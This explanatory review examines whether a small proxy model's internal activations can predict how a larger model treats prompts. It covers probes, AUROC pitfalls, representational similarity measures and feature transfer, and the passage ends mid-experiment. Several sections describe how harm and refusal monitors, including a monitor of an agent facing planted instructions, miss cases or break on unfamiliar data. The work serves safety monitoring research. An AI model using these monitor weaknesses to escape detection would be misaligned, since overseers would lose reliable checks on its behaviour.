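# Can a Small Model's Internal Signals Predict How a Larger Model Handles an Input?

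## What does it mean for a small model to stand in for a large one?

While a large language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers. Simple classifiers can use these numbers to predict, for instance, whether a request is harmful or whether the model's answer will be wrong. These detectors take little compute, but they require access to the model's internals, and a detector built for one model usually doesn't work on another. One way around these limits is to run the prompt through a smaller, accessible model, called a proxy model. A detector then uses the proxy's numbers to predict something about how the larger target model will handle the same prompt.

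The most obvious reason to use a proxy is that many strong models are closed. When Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar wrote *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), outsiders could see neither the internal states of GPT-4 and Claude nor the probabilities of their words. Commercial interfaces now commonly expose word probabilities but still not internal states, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026). A proxy can also assess a prompt before the large model starts, so an operator can block the prompt or send it elsewhere without paying for the large model.

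Models also change often, and each new one may require new labelled data, fitting and validation. A detector built on a fixed proxy model, or one that also works on the new model, would avoid some of that work.

Cost is a more mixed argument for using a small proxy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability can double the cost, and a small proxy is far cheaper than that. But whoever runs the target gets its internal numbers for free from running it, so for them a proxy is an extra expense, though often a small one. A small model also saves money in evaluation. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for evaluating a target ten times larger.

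### Activations and prefill

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examined models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in which this vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

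A layer adds to the vector it receives:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from the current token and those before it. The MLP, a small neural network, transforms the vector at that one position. The residual stream is the running sum passed from layer to layer.

Before writing anything, a model processes the whole prompt in a pass called prefill. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final prompt token's activation can draw on the entire prompt. *PreMaQ* (2026), which predicts the quality of generated code before the model writes it, takes its activations from that token for this reason, as do many other studies. In chat models, a few fixed formatting tokens follow the user's last word and open the model's turn, so "final" can mean either the user's last token or the last formatting token. The choice between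 them matters a good deal.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one, a researcher collects prompts with yes-or-no labels, runs them through the model, and keeps the activation h from one layer. A linear probe then computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single offset. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of a "yes". Training adjusts w and b to minimise cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs much more than a hesitant one. The language model itself stays frozen. In use, the operator picks a threshold and acts on any prompt above it. Kramár and colleagues describe essentially this procedure for the misuse probes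 that Google runs on Gemini. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough.

The weights w define a direction in activation space. The score depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction, so moving the activation at right angles to it, by any distance, does not change the score.

### Why a good AUROC can hide a useless alarm

Most papers report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 50%. Because AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in use.

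Suppose a detector scores 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. Fifty of the harmless prompts sound alarming and score above every harmful prompt, while the other 950 score below every harmful prompt. A random harmful prompt then outranks a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 95%. If the allowed false-positive rate is 1%, or ten false alarms, the threshold has to sit among the scores of the 50 alarming prompts. All the harmful prompts fall below it, so the detector's recall is zero. With a 5% allowance, it would catch all 100.

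Smoother, less contrived cases behave similarly. If the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations and means d standard deviations apart, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. At d = 2, AUROC is 92%, but recall is about 64% at a 5% false positive rate and about 37% at 1%.

A real detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a low false-alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an AI agent to predict whether it would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. One activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold Gao had fixed beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. That is a small sample, below Gao's own minimum of 40. Security researchers have long compared attacks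 by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) notes that AUROC does not show this figure.

Low false-positive rates are also hard to establish. Certifying any threshold at a 5% false-positive rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases by Gao's formula, and a 1% rate takes at least 299.

### Three arrangements

In **proxy reading**, the detector uses the proxy's activations, not the target's. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) use it to choose which of several models should answer a question. During training, they send questions to each target, grade the answers, and fit a predictor of those grades from an open model's prefill activations. Afterwards, only the open model has to process a new question before a target is chosen. This extra prefill added 0.76% to the cost in their pool of frontier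 models. The method therefore needs the target's written output only to build the training set. A detector that only has to recognise harmful prompts does not need the target even for training.

**Probe transfer** trains a probe on one model's activations and applies it to a target model's, which reduces the need for labeled data from the target. It requires access to the target's internals for every input, so outsiders with an ordinary commercial interface can't use it. It also can't make a prediction until the target has begun processing the input.

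Two models' activations usually differ in length, and their coordinates do not correspond even when the lengths match. Tsatsos avoids this problem by moving probes only between a base model and models trained from it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) instead chooses a few hundred anchor examples and describes each new input by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors. The list of angles has the same length and order in every model. The target model has to process the anchors once, without labels, and then supply activations for each input it receives. A team without access to the target could develop such a monitor and give it to the target's owner.

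The remaining arrangement is **sampling the proxy's written answers**. The small model responds to the prompt, perhaps several times, and its refusals, errors or inconsistencies serve as a forecast of the large model's behavior. This requires no activations from either model and no access to the target at prediction time, although checking the forecast still requires the target's outputs. It takes more compute than proxy reading because the proxy has to generate text, whereas a probe needs only the prefill.

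Shrivastava and colleagues used a similar method, keeping GPT-4's answer but taking as its confidence score the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer. Across twelve question sets, this separated GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-4's stated confidence did, with an "AUC" of 82.1% against 80.5%. (Their "AUC" is GPT-4's accuracy averaged over different shares of questions it may skip, so it is not comparable with AUROC; random scores would give 73.5%.) They suggest that questions which are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, which is plausible but concerns the questions more than GPT-4.

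### A property of the input, or of the response

A detector can predict a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, or a property of the target's response, such as whether the target will comply. Papers often conflate these two kinds of prediction.

A probe on a small model can correctly detect that a prompt is harmful without predicting how a target model will respond. For example, a prompt might ask for a convincing phishing email, presented as material for a staff training course. The dataset labels it harmful regardless of which model receives it, and the probe correctly scores it 0.97. Suppose target A refuses and target B writes the email. The small model's activations depend only on the prompt, so the score is 0.97 in both cases and carries no information about which target received it. Whether a high score is taken to predict refusal or compliance, the prediction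 will be wrong for one of the two targets.

Such disagreements are common. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared fifteen open models and found that every pair disagreed on between 115 and 317 prompts, with one model refusing and the other not. Their test takes the prompts where models A and B disagree, adds the AUROC of A's score for A's refusals to the AUROC of B's score for B's refusals, and subtracts one. If both scores are the same function of the prompt, the result is exactly zero, because A refuses the prompts that B doesn't and vice versa, so any pair of prompts ranked correctly for A is ranked wrongly for B. One harm probe on one proxy, used unchanged for every target, must therefore score zero. Only labels from a particular target can make the detector specific to that target, which is why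 Varshney and colleagues train a separate output for each.

Harmfulness and refusal are also distinct within a single model. The 2025 paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a separate direction in activation space for each. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model classify a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas pushing along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals while the model still classifies the instruction as harmless. Mishra and colleagues applied one detection method at two positions. It scored 0.04 on their disagreement test at the last token of the user's instruction and 0.23 at the last formatting token before the reply. The later position carries much more information about whether the model itself will refuse. This is a problem for a proxy because the signal reflects whether the small model will refuse, and the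 target may respond differently.

The same split appears when predicting correctness. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on the same activations to predict either how difficult students had found a maths problem or how often the model itself solved it. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success. A proxy that recognises hard questions is useful, but difficulty alone cannot identify which models will answer correctly. Varshney and colleagues found that, on 61.5% of the questions in their frontier pool, at least one of the eleven models was right and at least one was wrong.

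### What a fair test needs

A claim about how the target responds needs labels taken from the target's own responses, and someone has to check those labels. Mishra and colleagues first counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase. When they audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help; most of the others were partial, sanitised or refusals in different words. Such labels could make a detector look better or worse than it is. The comparison should also account for question difficulty, because, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns, a probe can succeed across questions merely by recognising the hard ones.

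The test inputs should also differ in kind from the training inputs. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, and the probes exceeded 98% accuracy on held-back prompts from the same datasets. Most performed far worse on unfamiliar datasets. One probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 99.4% to 0.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the dangerous content but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the prompts. Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, but it caught only between 19% and 34% in another.

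A proxy's activations should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the text. The activations are a fixed function of the prompt, so they cannot contain information about the outcome that the prompt lacks, as Gao proves for activations in general. They can make that information easier for a small classifier to extract, but whether they do has to be tested. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, simple word counts nearly matched the probes on familiar data. Tsatsos used prompts that put the same alarming words in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). On these, the probes did clearly better, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 against 0.73 for the best text classifier. On a second benchmark, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model.

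## How similar are the representations of small and large models?

If a small model and a large one arrange their representations of prompts similarly, a distinction that a probe can detect in the large model has a fair chance of being detectable in the small one too. Several groups have measured this similarity for pairs of language models. Their scores range from about 0.1 to 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, and much of that variation comes from which similarity measure and texts they used.

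### Why the raw numbers do not line up

Two models' activation vectors can differ greatly in length. Among the models compared in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the vector has 3,200 entries in the 3-billion-parameter OpenLlama and 8,192 in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Even when the lengths match, the coordinates don't correspond, because the axes are largely arbitrary. Rotating all of a model's activations and applying the opposite rotation to the weights that take them as input would change the activation values but leave the model's outputs the same. Training starts from random weights, and nothing pushes two runs towards the same axes.

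Researchers therefore compare relations between inputs. They run the same texts through both models, measure the distance between every pair of texts in each model, and check whether the two sets of distances agree. Rotating a model's activations does not change these distances. Most of the language studies first average the activations over all the tokens of a text. Probes usually read only the final prompt token, so the similarity scores are somewhat indirect evidence about probes.

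### Three measures on five prompts

Suppose a small model has two numbers per activation and a large model has three. The values here are invented.

| Prompt | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | (−6, 1) | (1, 6, 5) |
| How do I bake a cake? | (−6, −1) | (−1, 6, 5) |
| How do I recover my password? | (4, 2) | (2, −4, 5) |
| How do I recover my colleague's password? | (4, 1) | (−3, −4, 5) |
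| How do I store my passwords? | (4, −3) | (1, −4, 5) |

Both models place baking far from passwords, but they arrange the password prompts differently. The small model puts the two "recover" prompts close together, while the large model groups the two innocent prompts and keeps the one about the colleague's password separate.

Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, starts by subtracting each model's average activation, which removes the constant 5. It then takes the inner product of every pair of prompts (multiply matching entries and add), giving a table K for the small model and a table L for the large one. The score is

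CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs i and j, including a prompt with itself. Here that comes to 14,400 / 14,656, or 0.98. A score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional. The baking-versus-passwords axis contributes 14,400 to each sum under the root, and the other axis contributes only 256. The models do not agree at all on that second axis, but CKA barely registers it, since the formula squares the variation along each axis and the largest one swamps the rest.

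Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of prompts in each model and computes the rank correlation of the two lists. Five prompts make ten pairs. In both models, the six distances between prompts on different topics are larger than the four between prompts on the same topic, but the order within each group differs between the models, and the correlation is 0.59.

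The mutual nearest-neighbour score asks which prompts lie closest to each prompt. With k neighbours per prompt, it is

score = average over prompts of (neighbours shared by both models / k)

With k = 1, the nearest neighbour is the same in both models for the two baking prompts and different for the other three, so the score is 2/5, or 0.40. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 for n = 5 prompts.

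The same two models score 0.98, 0.59 or 0.40, depending on the measure. A detector for account theft would have to single out the prompt about the colleague's password. In the large model a linear probe can do this, because that prompt has by far the lowest first entry. In the small model the prompt lies on the straight line between the two other password prompts, so no linear probe can score it above both, despite the CKA of 0.98. A probe can also carry over when similarity scores are low, because it needs only one good direction, and two models could share that direction even if most neighbours differ between them. Whether a probe carries over therefore needs to be tested directly.

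### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to images and texts.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They measured the overlap of the models' ten nearest neighbours on 1,000 photographs and scored each model on 19 image classification tasks. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another, while the weak models varied. The second experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the images, and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families processed the captions. The better a language model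 was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" makes claims about scale that go beyond its measurements. Its "capacity hypothesis" holds that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge on a shared representation. A larger model can express more functions, so if a best representation exists, the larger model is more likely to be able to reach it. The paper also proposes that a model with many tasks to solve has fewer workable representations, and that large networks tend towards simple solutions.

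This only partly supports using a small model as a proxy. It suggests that two large models will resemble each other, but a small model may still differ from them. Huh and colleagues expected a poorer representation to match a richer one only up to a limit, which depends partly on each model's capacity. Neither of their two experiments compared a small language model with a large one on the same text.

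The trend also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They preferred nearest neighbours because CKA also compares how two models relate unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and those relations may not matter. The link between performance and similarity gives the hypothesis much of its philosophical importance. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) treat it as an open puzzle that this link holds for neighbour overlap but not for measures such as CKA.

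### Correcting the measures for size

Larger models can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Model width can inflate CKA. Two unrelated sets of vectors score above zero when the vectors are long and the inputs are few. For independent random vectors with d entries and n inputs, the score is roughly d/(n + d), or about 0.8 with 4,096 entries and 1,024 captions. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it still grows with width. The neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

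The other effect comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 32 and 40 layers have 1,280 possible pairs, so the best match can score high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of captions and images, repeated the whole analysis (including the search for the best layers), and did this many times, 200 in their tests on synthetic data. They took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded and rescaled the real score s:

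calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.50 with τ at 0.40 thus becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same three language families and the same number of captions as Huh and colleagues. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A further test suggested that the models increasingly match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim that models converge on shared neighbourhoods the Aristotelian hypothesis.

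Koepke and colleagues dispute that the similarity is local. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 captions, and in a collection that small, the nearest caption may share only a broad topic with the original. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the ten-neighbour overlap between OpenLlama and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed level only when they kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection as it grew. They conclude that images and text share coarse categories but little fine structure.

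They also checked whether stronger language models keep becoming more similar to vision models. Across 55 language models, the trend partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense, but it levelled off for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. It is therefore doubtful that models become more alike as a general rule as they get bigger. But all of these results compare text models with image models, which demands more similarity than a small model needs to serve as a proxy for a larger one.

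### Language models compared with language models

Overlap might fall in a large collection whatever the models, so Koepke and colleagues compared OpenLlama-3B with OpenLlama-13B on the same captions as a control. The two models picked the same nearest caption 59% to 62% of the time, and this rate barely changed as the collection grew from 1,024 captions to a million, where chance agreement would be about one in a million. This is the most direct comparison here of a small language model with a larger one, and the result is encouraging. But the models belong to one family and differ only fourfold in size, so this is close to a best case, and they still picked different captions about two times in five.

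In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested a much more mixed group of 16 models. Eight are BERT-style encoders, which read text in both directions, two are versions of GPT-2, and six are newer open models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The inputs were 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections. Over all pairs of sentences, the average RSA between models was about 0.53.

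Wu and Khosla then restricted the comparison to sentences that lie close together. They kept a pair only if one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models, then correlated the two models' distance ranks for the remaining pairs. Agreement was near 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 50 sentences and about 0.31 with 2,000. The lower agreement in small neighbourhoods is partly expected, since distances within them differ little and slight disagreements can reorder them. But the method does not always produce lower local scores. In a toy example with identical neighbourhoods but rearranged topics, the local score was 1.00 and the global score was 0.14.

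This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that local agreement was the part that held up, because the two studies measure different things. Gröger and colleagues asked whether similarity rises with capability, and found that the rise survives calibration for neighbours but mostly not for global measures. Wu and Khosla asked how much a given pair of models agrees at each distance. Local agreement can be low and still be the part that grows, and Wu and Khosla make a similar point. The local measures also differ, because one counts shared neighbours and the other compares distances among them. Gröger and colleagues found little agreement on distances between neighbours, which fits the low score of 0.10. The "scale" in Wu and Khosla's title refers to distance, not model size. They average over all pairs, so their figures do not show whether a small and a large model agree less than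 two large ones.

Similarity scores also vary between studies, so they are hard to interpret without knowing which layers and texts were compared. Koepke and colleagues measured RSA scores of 0.92 to 0.99 between language models, far above Wu and Khosla's 0.53. Wu and Khosla always used the second-to-last layer, whereas Koepke and colleagues searched for the best-matching layers of each pair. Koepke and colleagues also used detailed captions written by a Gemini model instead of single sentences, and they included no BERT-style encoders. With the original short captions, their score for one pair of models from different families fell to 0.75.

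### What predicts similarity besides size

Models from the same family tend to have more similar representations, although the clearest numbers come from vision models. Koepke and colleagues measured an RSA of about 0.95 between vision models of the same family and about 0.82 between models from two different families. Same-family pairs also had the highest neighbour scores, and small models and cross-family pairs had the lowest. An operator should probably choose a proxy from the target's own family if one is available, which it won't be for a closed target with no open models in its family.

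Models of one family usually share training data, which seems to be part of the reason their representations are similar. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied the overlap in their training data from none to all. They did this with image classifiers, image generators and a small GPT-style language model. In nearly all cases, CKA rose with the overlap, including on test data unlike the training data.

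Overlap between tasks also increased similarity. In one experiment, both image classifiers saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The more the labels had in common, the higher the CKA. Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and similarity, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. These three figures come from different sets of models and data, so the ranking is only suggestive. On two image collections, however, models that shared more classes had less similar representations of familiar images.

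Li and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, so they could not show the effect of changing it. Bangachev and colleagues instead looked for patterns in existing models. They compared all 435 pairs among 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, image and combined image–text models of up to 4 billion parameters. They then fitted a regression that predicts each pair's similarity from size, depth, width, training objective, amount of training data and year of release.

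Pairs of models were more alike when both were trained on text alone, when both had seen a lot of data, and when both were recent. Many of these properties are correlated (newer models tend to have more data, and deeper ones are larger), so the regression cannot cleanly separate their effects. Still, it suggests that the weaker model in a pair limits how similar the two are. A small model trained on a lot of text may therefore be a better proxy for a larger one than its parameter count suggests.

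Similarity also depends on the layer. In multilingual models, the representations of a sentence and its translation are most alike in the middle layers, while layers near the input and output are more language-specific. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, reproduced this pattern with small transformers trained on artificial languages that share their abstract structure but not their surface rules. It appeared even between two separate models that had each learned only one of the languages. If the same holds for small and large models, the middle layers are the natural place to look for similar representations.

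Doshi and colleagues call two representations *similar* if they have the same neighbourhoods, and *aligned* if they also encode the shared information along the same directions. A classifier trained on one representation can work on the other without refitting only if the two are aligned. In their experiments, alignment within a model appeared when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages.

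### Why an average says little about unusual inputs

A detector has to work on a small set of unusual inputs, which barely affect a similarity score averaged over mostly ordinary text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce output it was trained to refuse. If two models share 60% of neighbours on the ordinary prompts and none on the jailbreaks, the overall score is still 59.4%. RSA is even less sensitive, since only about 2% of all pairs include a jailbreak and only about 0.01% consist of two.

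There is also evidence that models' representations are less similar on odd inputs. Wu and Khosla gave both models the same altered sentences. Replacing a single noun, verb or adjective with an invented word left the RSA at about 0.48. It was 0.38 for lists of real words without sentence structure, 0.34 for sentences with invented content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Since some similarity remains even on nonsense, part of it must come from things other than meaning, perhaps spelling or length, which is a reason for caution about the scores on normal text too.

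Rare words show a similar pattern. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, in groups of 500 from the most to the least frequent. Similarity fell steadily as words became rarer, and the drop was roughly proportional to one over the square root of word frequency. Statistical estimates from limited samples have errors of this form, so models probably learn rare words from fewer examples and each makes its own errors. The decline remained when they used only single-token words or only one part of speech.

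In another experiment, Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions. Changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" cut the RSA from 0.43 to 0.18, so the agreement between models depends on negation. But swapping the president and the doctor in "The president advised the doctor" made almost no difference. Two models could therefore have nearly the same RSA even if they treated these roles quite differently. Many safety distinctions likewise involve nearly the same words but a different actor, owner or purpose. Harmful requests and similar harmless ones are also likely to lie close together, where Wu and Khosla found the least agreement between models.

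They also ran text from public datasets through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and dropped whatever it flagged, so their figures leave out much of the relevant material. The other language studies used captions, single words, translations or small text collections. Neighbour overlap within a set of harmful prompts and their closest harmless counterparts would be a more useful figure for a detector.

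## Do models of different sizes share the same features?

Researchers have also compared models one feature at a time, because models that are similar overall can still differ in the few directions a detector needs. A feature is a direction that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a weapon.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Many neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron in a 70-million-parameter model that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap.

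A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network trained on the activations of one layer. From an activation x with d entries, it computes

f = σ(xW_e + b_e)

x̂ = fW_d + b_d

The vector f has one entry for each feature in a learned dictionary, which usually has many more than d features. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in the common TopK version it keeps only the k largest values. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most of f at zero, so the autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few dictionary directions.

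Each feature works rather like a probe trained without labels. One column of W_e gives the direction that detects the feature, and one row of W_d gives the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Matching features by when they fire

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers pair the features of two models by their firing patterns. They run the same text through both models, record how strongly each feature fires on each token, and correlate every feature of one model with every feature of the other. Each feature's match is the one it correlates with most. Two features that fire on "Tuesday" and almost nowhere else will correlate strongly, whatever their directions. If the models split text into different tokens, they first have to align the tokens.

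*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to single neurons, using 100 million tokens to compare five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. A neuron counted as universal if its best correlations in the other copies exceeded a randomly rotated baseline by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.16% in GPT-2 small met this threshold. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as a particular letter or medical text. The low percentages may therefore reflect how poorly single neurons correspond to features.

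*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs autoencoder features from two models by correlation, then tests whether the directions of the paired features are arranged alike in both models. One measure, SVCCA, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well linear maps can line up the main directions of two spaces. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. Another measure, RSA, was much lower, at 0.195.

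The 0.70 describes only the features that matched well. Lan and colleagues dropped features that fire mainly on punctuation or blanks, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same match, typically leaving about 20% of pairs. They also correlated the Gemma features on only 22,500 tokens. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would have fired about twice, too few times for a reliable match.

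### Carrying features across with a fitted map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did not have to match two finished dictionaries. They fitted a map between the residual streams of a small and a large model and used it to carry features across. The map is affine, meaning that it multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. There is one map in each direction:

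large ≈ small × P↑ + b↑

small ≈ large × P↓ + b↓

Chen and colleagues fitted both maps on ordinary web text by minimising the squared error, with an extra penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original. They chose pairs of models from the same family with the same tokenizer: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

As a first test, they ran the early layers of one model, converted the activations, and finished in the other model. Alone, Gemma 2B has a next-token loss of 2.52 and Gemma 9B a loss of 2.36 (lower is better). Starting in 2B and finishing in 9B gave 3.28, while the reverse gave 2.73. For Pythia, the small model's loss was 3.60 alone and the large model's was 3.14. Going from small to large gave 3.99, and from large to small 4.21. The converted activations were usable, but in both pairs, starting in the small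 model and finishing in the large one gave a higher loss than using the small model alone.

To carry over an autoencoder, one can convert the large model's activation down, apply the small model's autoencoder, and convert the result back up. Because the conversions are affine, they can be folded into the autoencoder's weights:

W_e′ = P↓W_e and b_e′ = b↓W_e + b_e

W_d′ = W_dP↑ and b_d′ = b_dP↑ + b↑

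This gives an autoencoder for the large model without training one on it, but a fairly poor one. The share of variance it failed to explain rose from 21% on Gemma 2B to 42% on 9B, and from 17% to 52% for the Pythia pair. This is partly because it can only use what fits into the small model's space, at most 2,304 of 3,584 dimensions for Gemma. It was still a good starting point for further training. On Pythia 160M, starting from the transferred weights reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%.

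A linear probe can be transferred in the same way, with weights w on the small model becoming P↓w on the large one. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and transferred to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on 160M. Transferred probes that used only a few autoencoder features beat probes that used randomly chosen features on most datasets, but they did badly on programming code and on identifying languages. Refitting their weights on the same features restored the accuracy, so the features still contained the information and only the transferred weights were wrong.

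The harder test used steering vectors, which are directions along which researchers push a model's activations to change its output. Chen and colleagues computed one for each of 20 European languages from the average difference between activations on that language and on English. They then gave the steered model 163 English prompts and counted how many it answered in the chosen language.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
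|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |

The Greek result is the most instructive. Both models have a direction that makes them answer in Greek, but the map does not take one to the other. Languages that were more common in web text tended to transfer better, so the map probably had too little Greek to learn from. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that the larger model lacks a feature. A map fitted on ordinary text could fail on jailbreaks for the same reason. (The French row has a different problem. The 9B model's own vector barely worked, so that column is not always an upper limit.)

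Chen and colleagues also examined which kinds of feature carry over, this time in GPT-2. They had another language model change the content of sentences but keep their structure, turning "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" into something like "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. They scored transfer by multiplying each feature's activation by its effect on the next token and correlating the result between the two models. Structural features carried over fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to carry over either very well or very badly, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. Most features useful for a safety detector would count as semantic here, so an average transfer score is a poor guide to how well any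 one of them carries over.

Steering chat models to follow formatting instructions worked less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the map was not trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Those are also the tokens where Mishra and colleagues found the most information about whether a model will refuse.

### Models with no training text in common

All of Chen and colleagues' pairs come from within one family, so shared training data could explain much of their success. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* by comparing models each trained on separate text in a single language. The main models each have 125 million parameters and share an architecture but not a vocabulary.

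They ran translated sentence pairs through two models and fitted a rotation W between the activations X and Y:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The constraint prevents W from stretching or squashing the space. The fit used about 4,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages. On held-out sentences, the activation nearest to a sentence's rotated activation was that of its translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. A less constrained affine map gave a smaller squared error but matched sentences to their translations only 81.4% of the time.

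Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the rotation also transfers facts between models. For example, the English model might read "The capital of France is" while the German model reads "The capital of Japan is" in German. They rotated the English model's activations at "France" and substituted them for the German model's activations at "Japan", from a chosen layer to the last. The trial succeeded if this raised the probability that the German model gave to the French capital.

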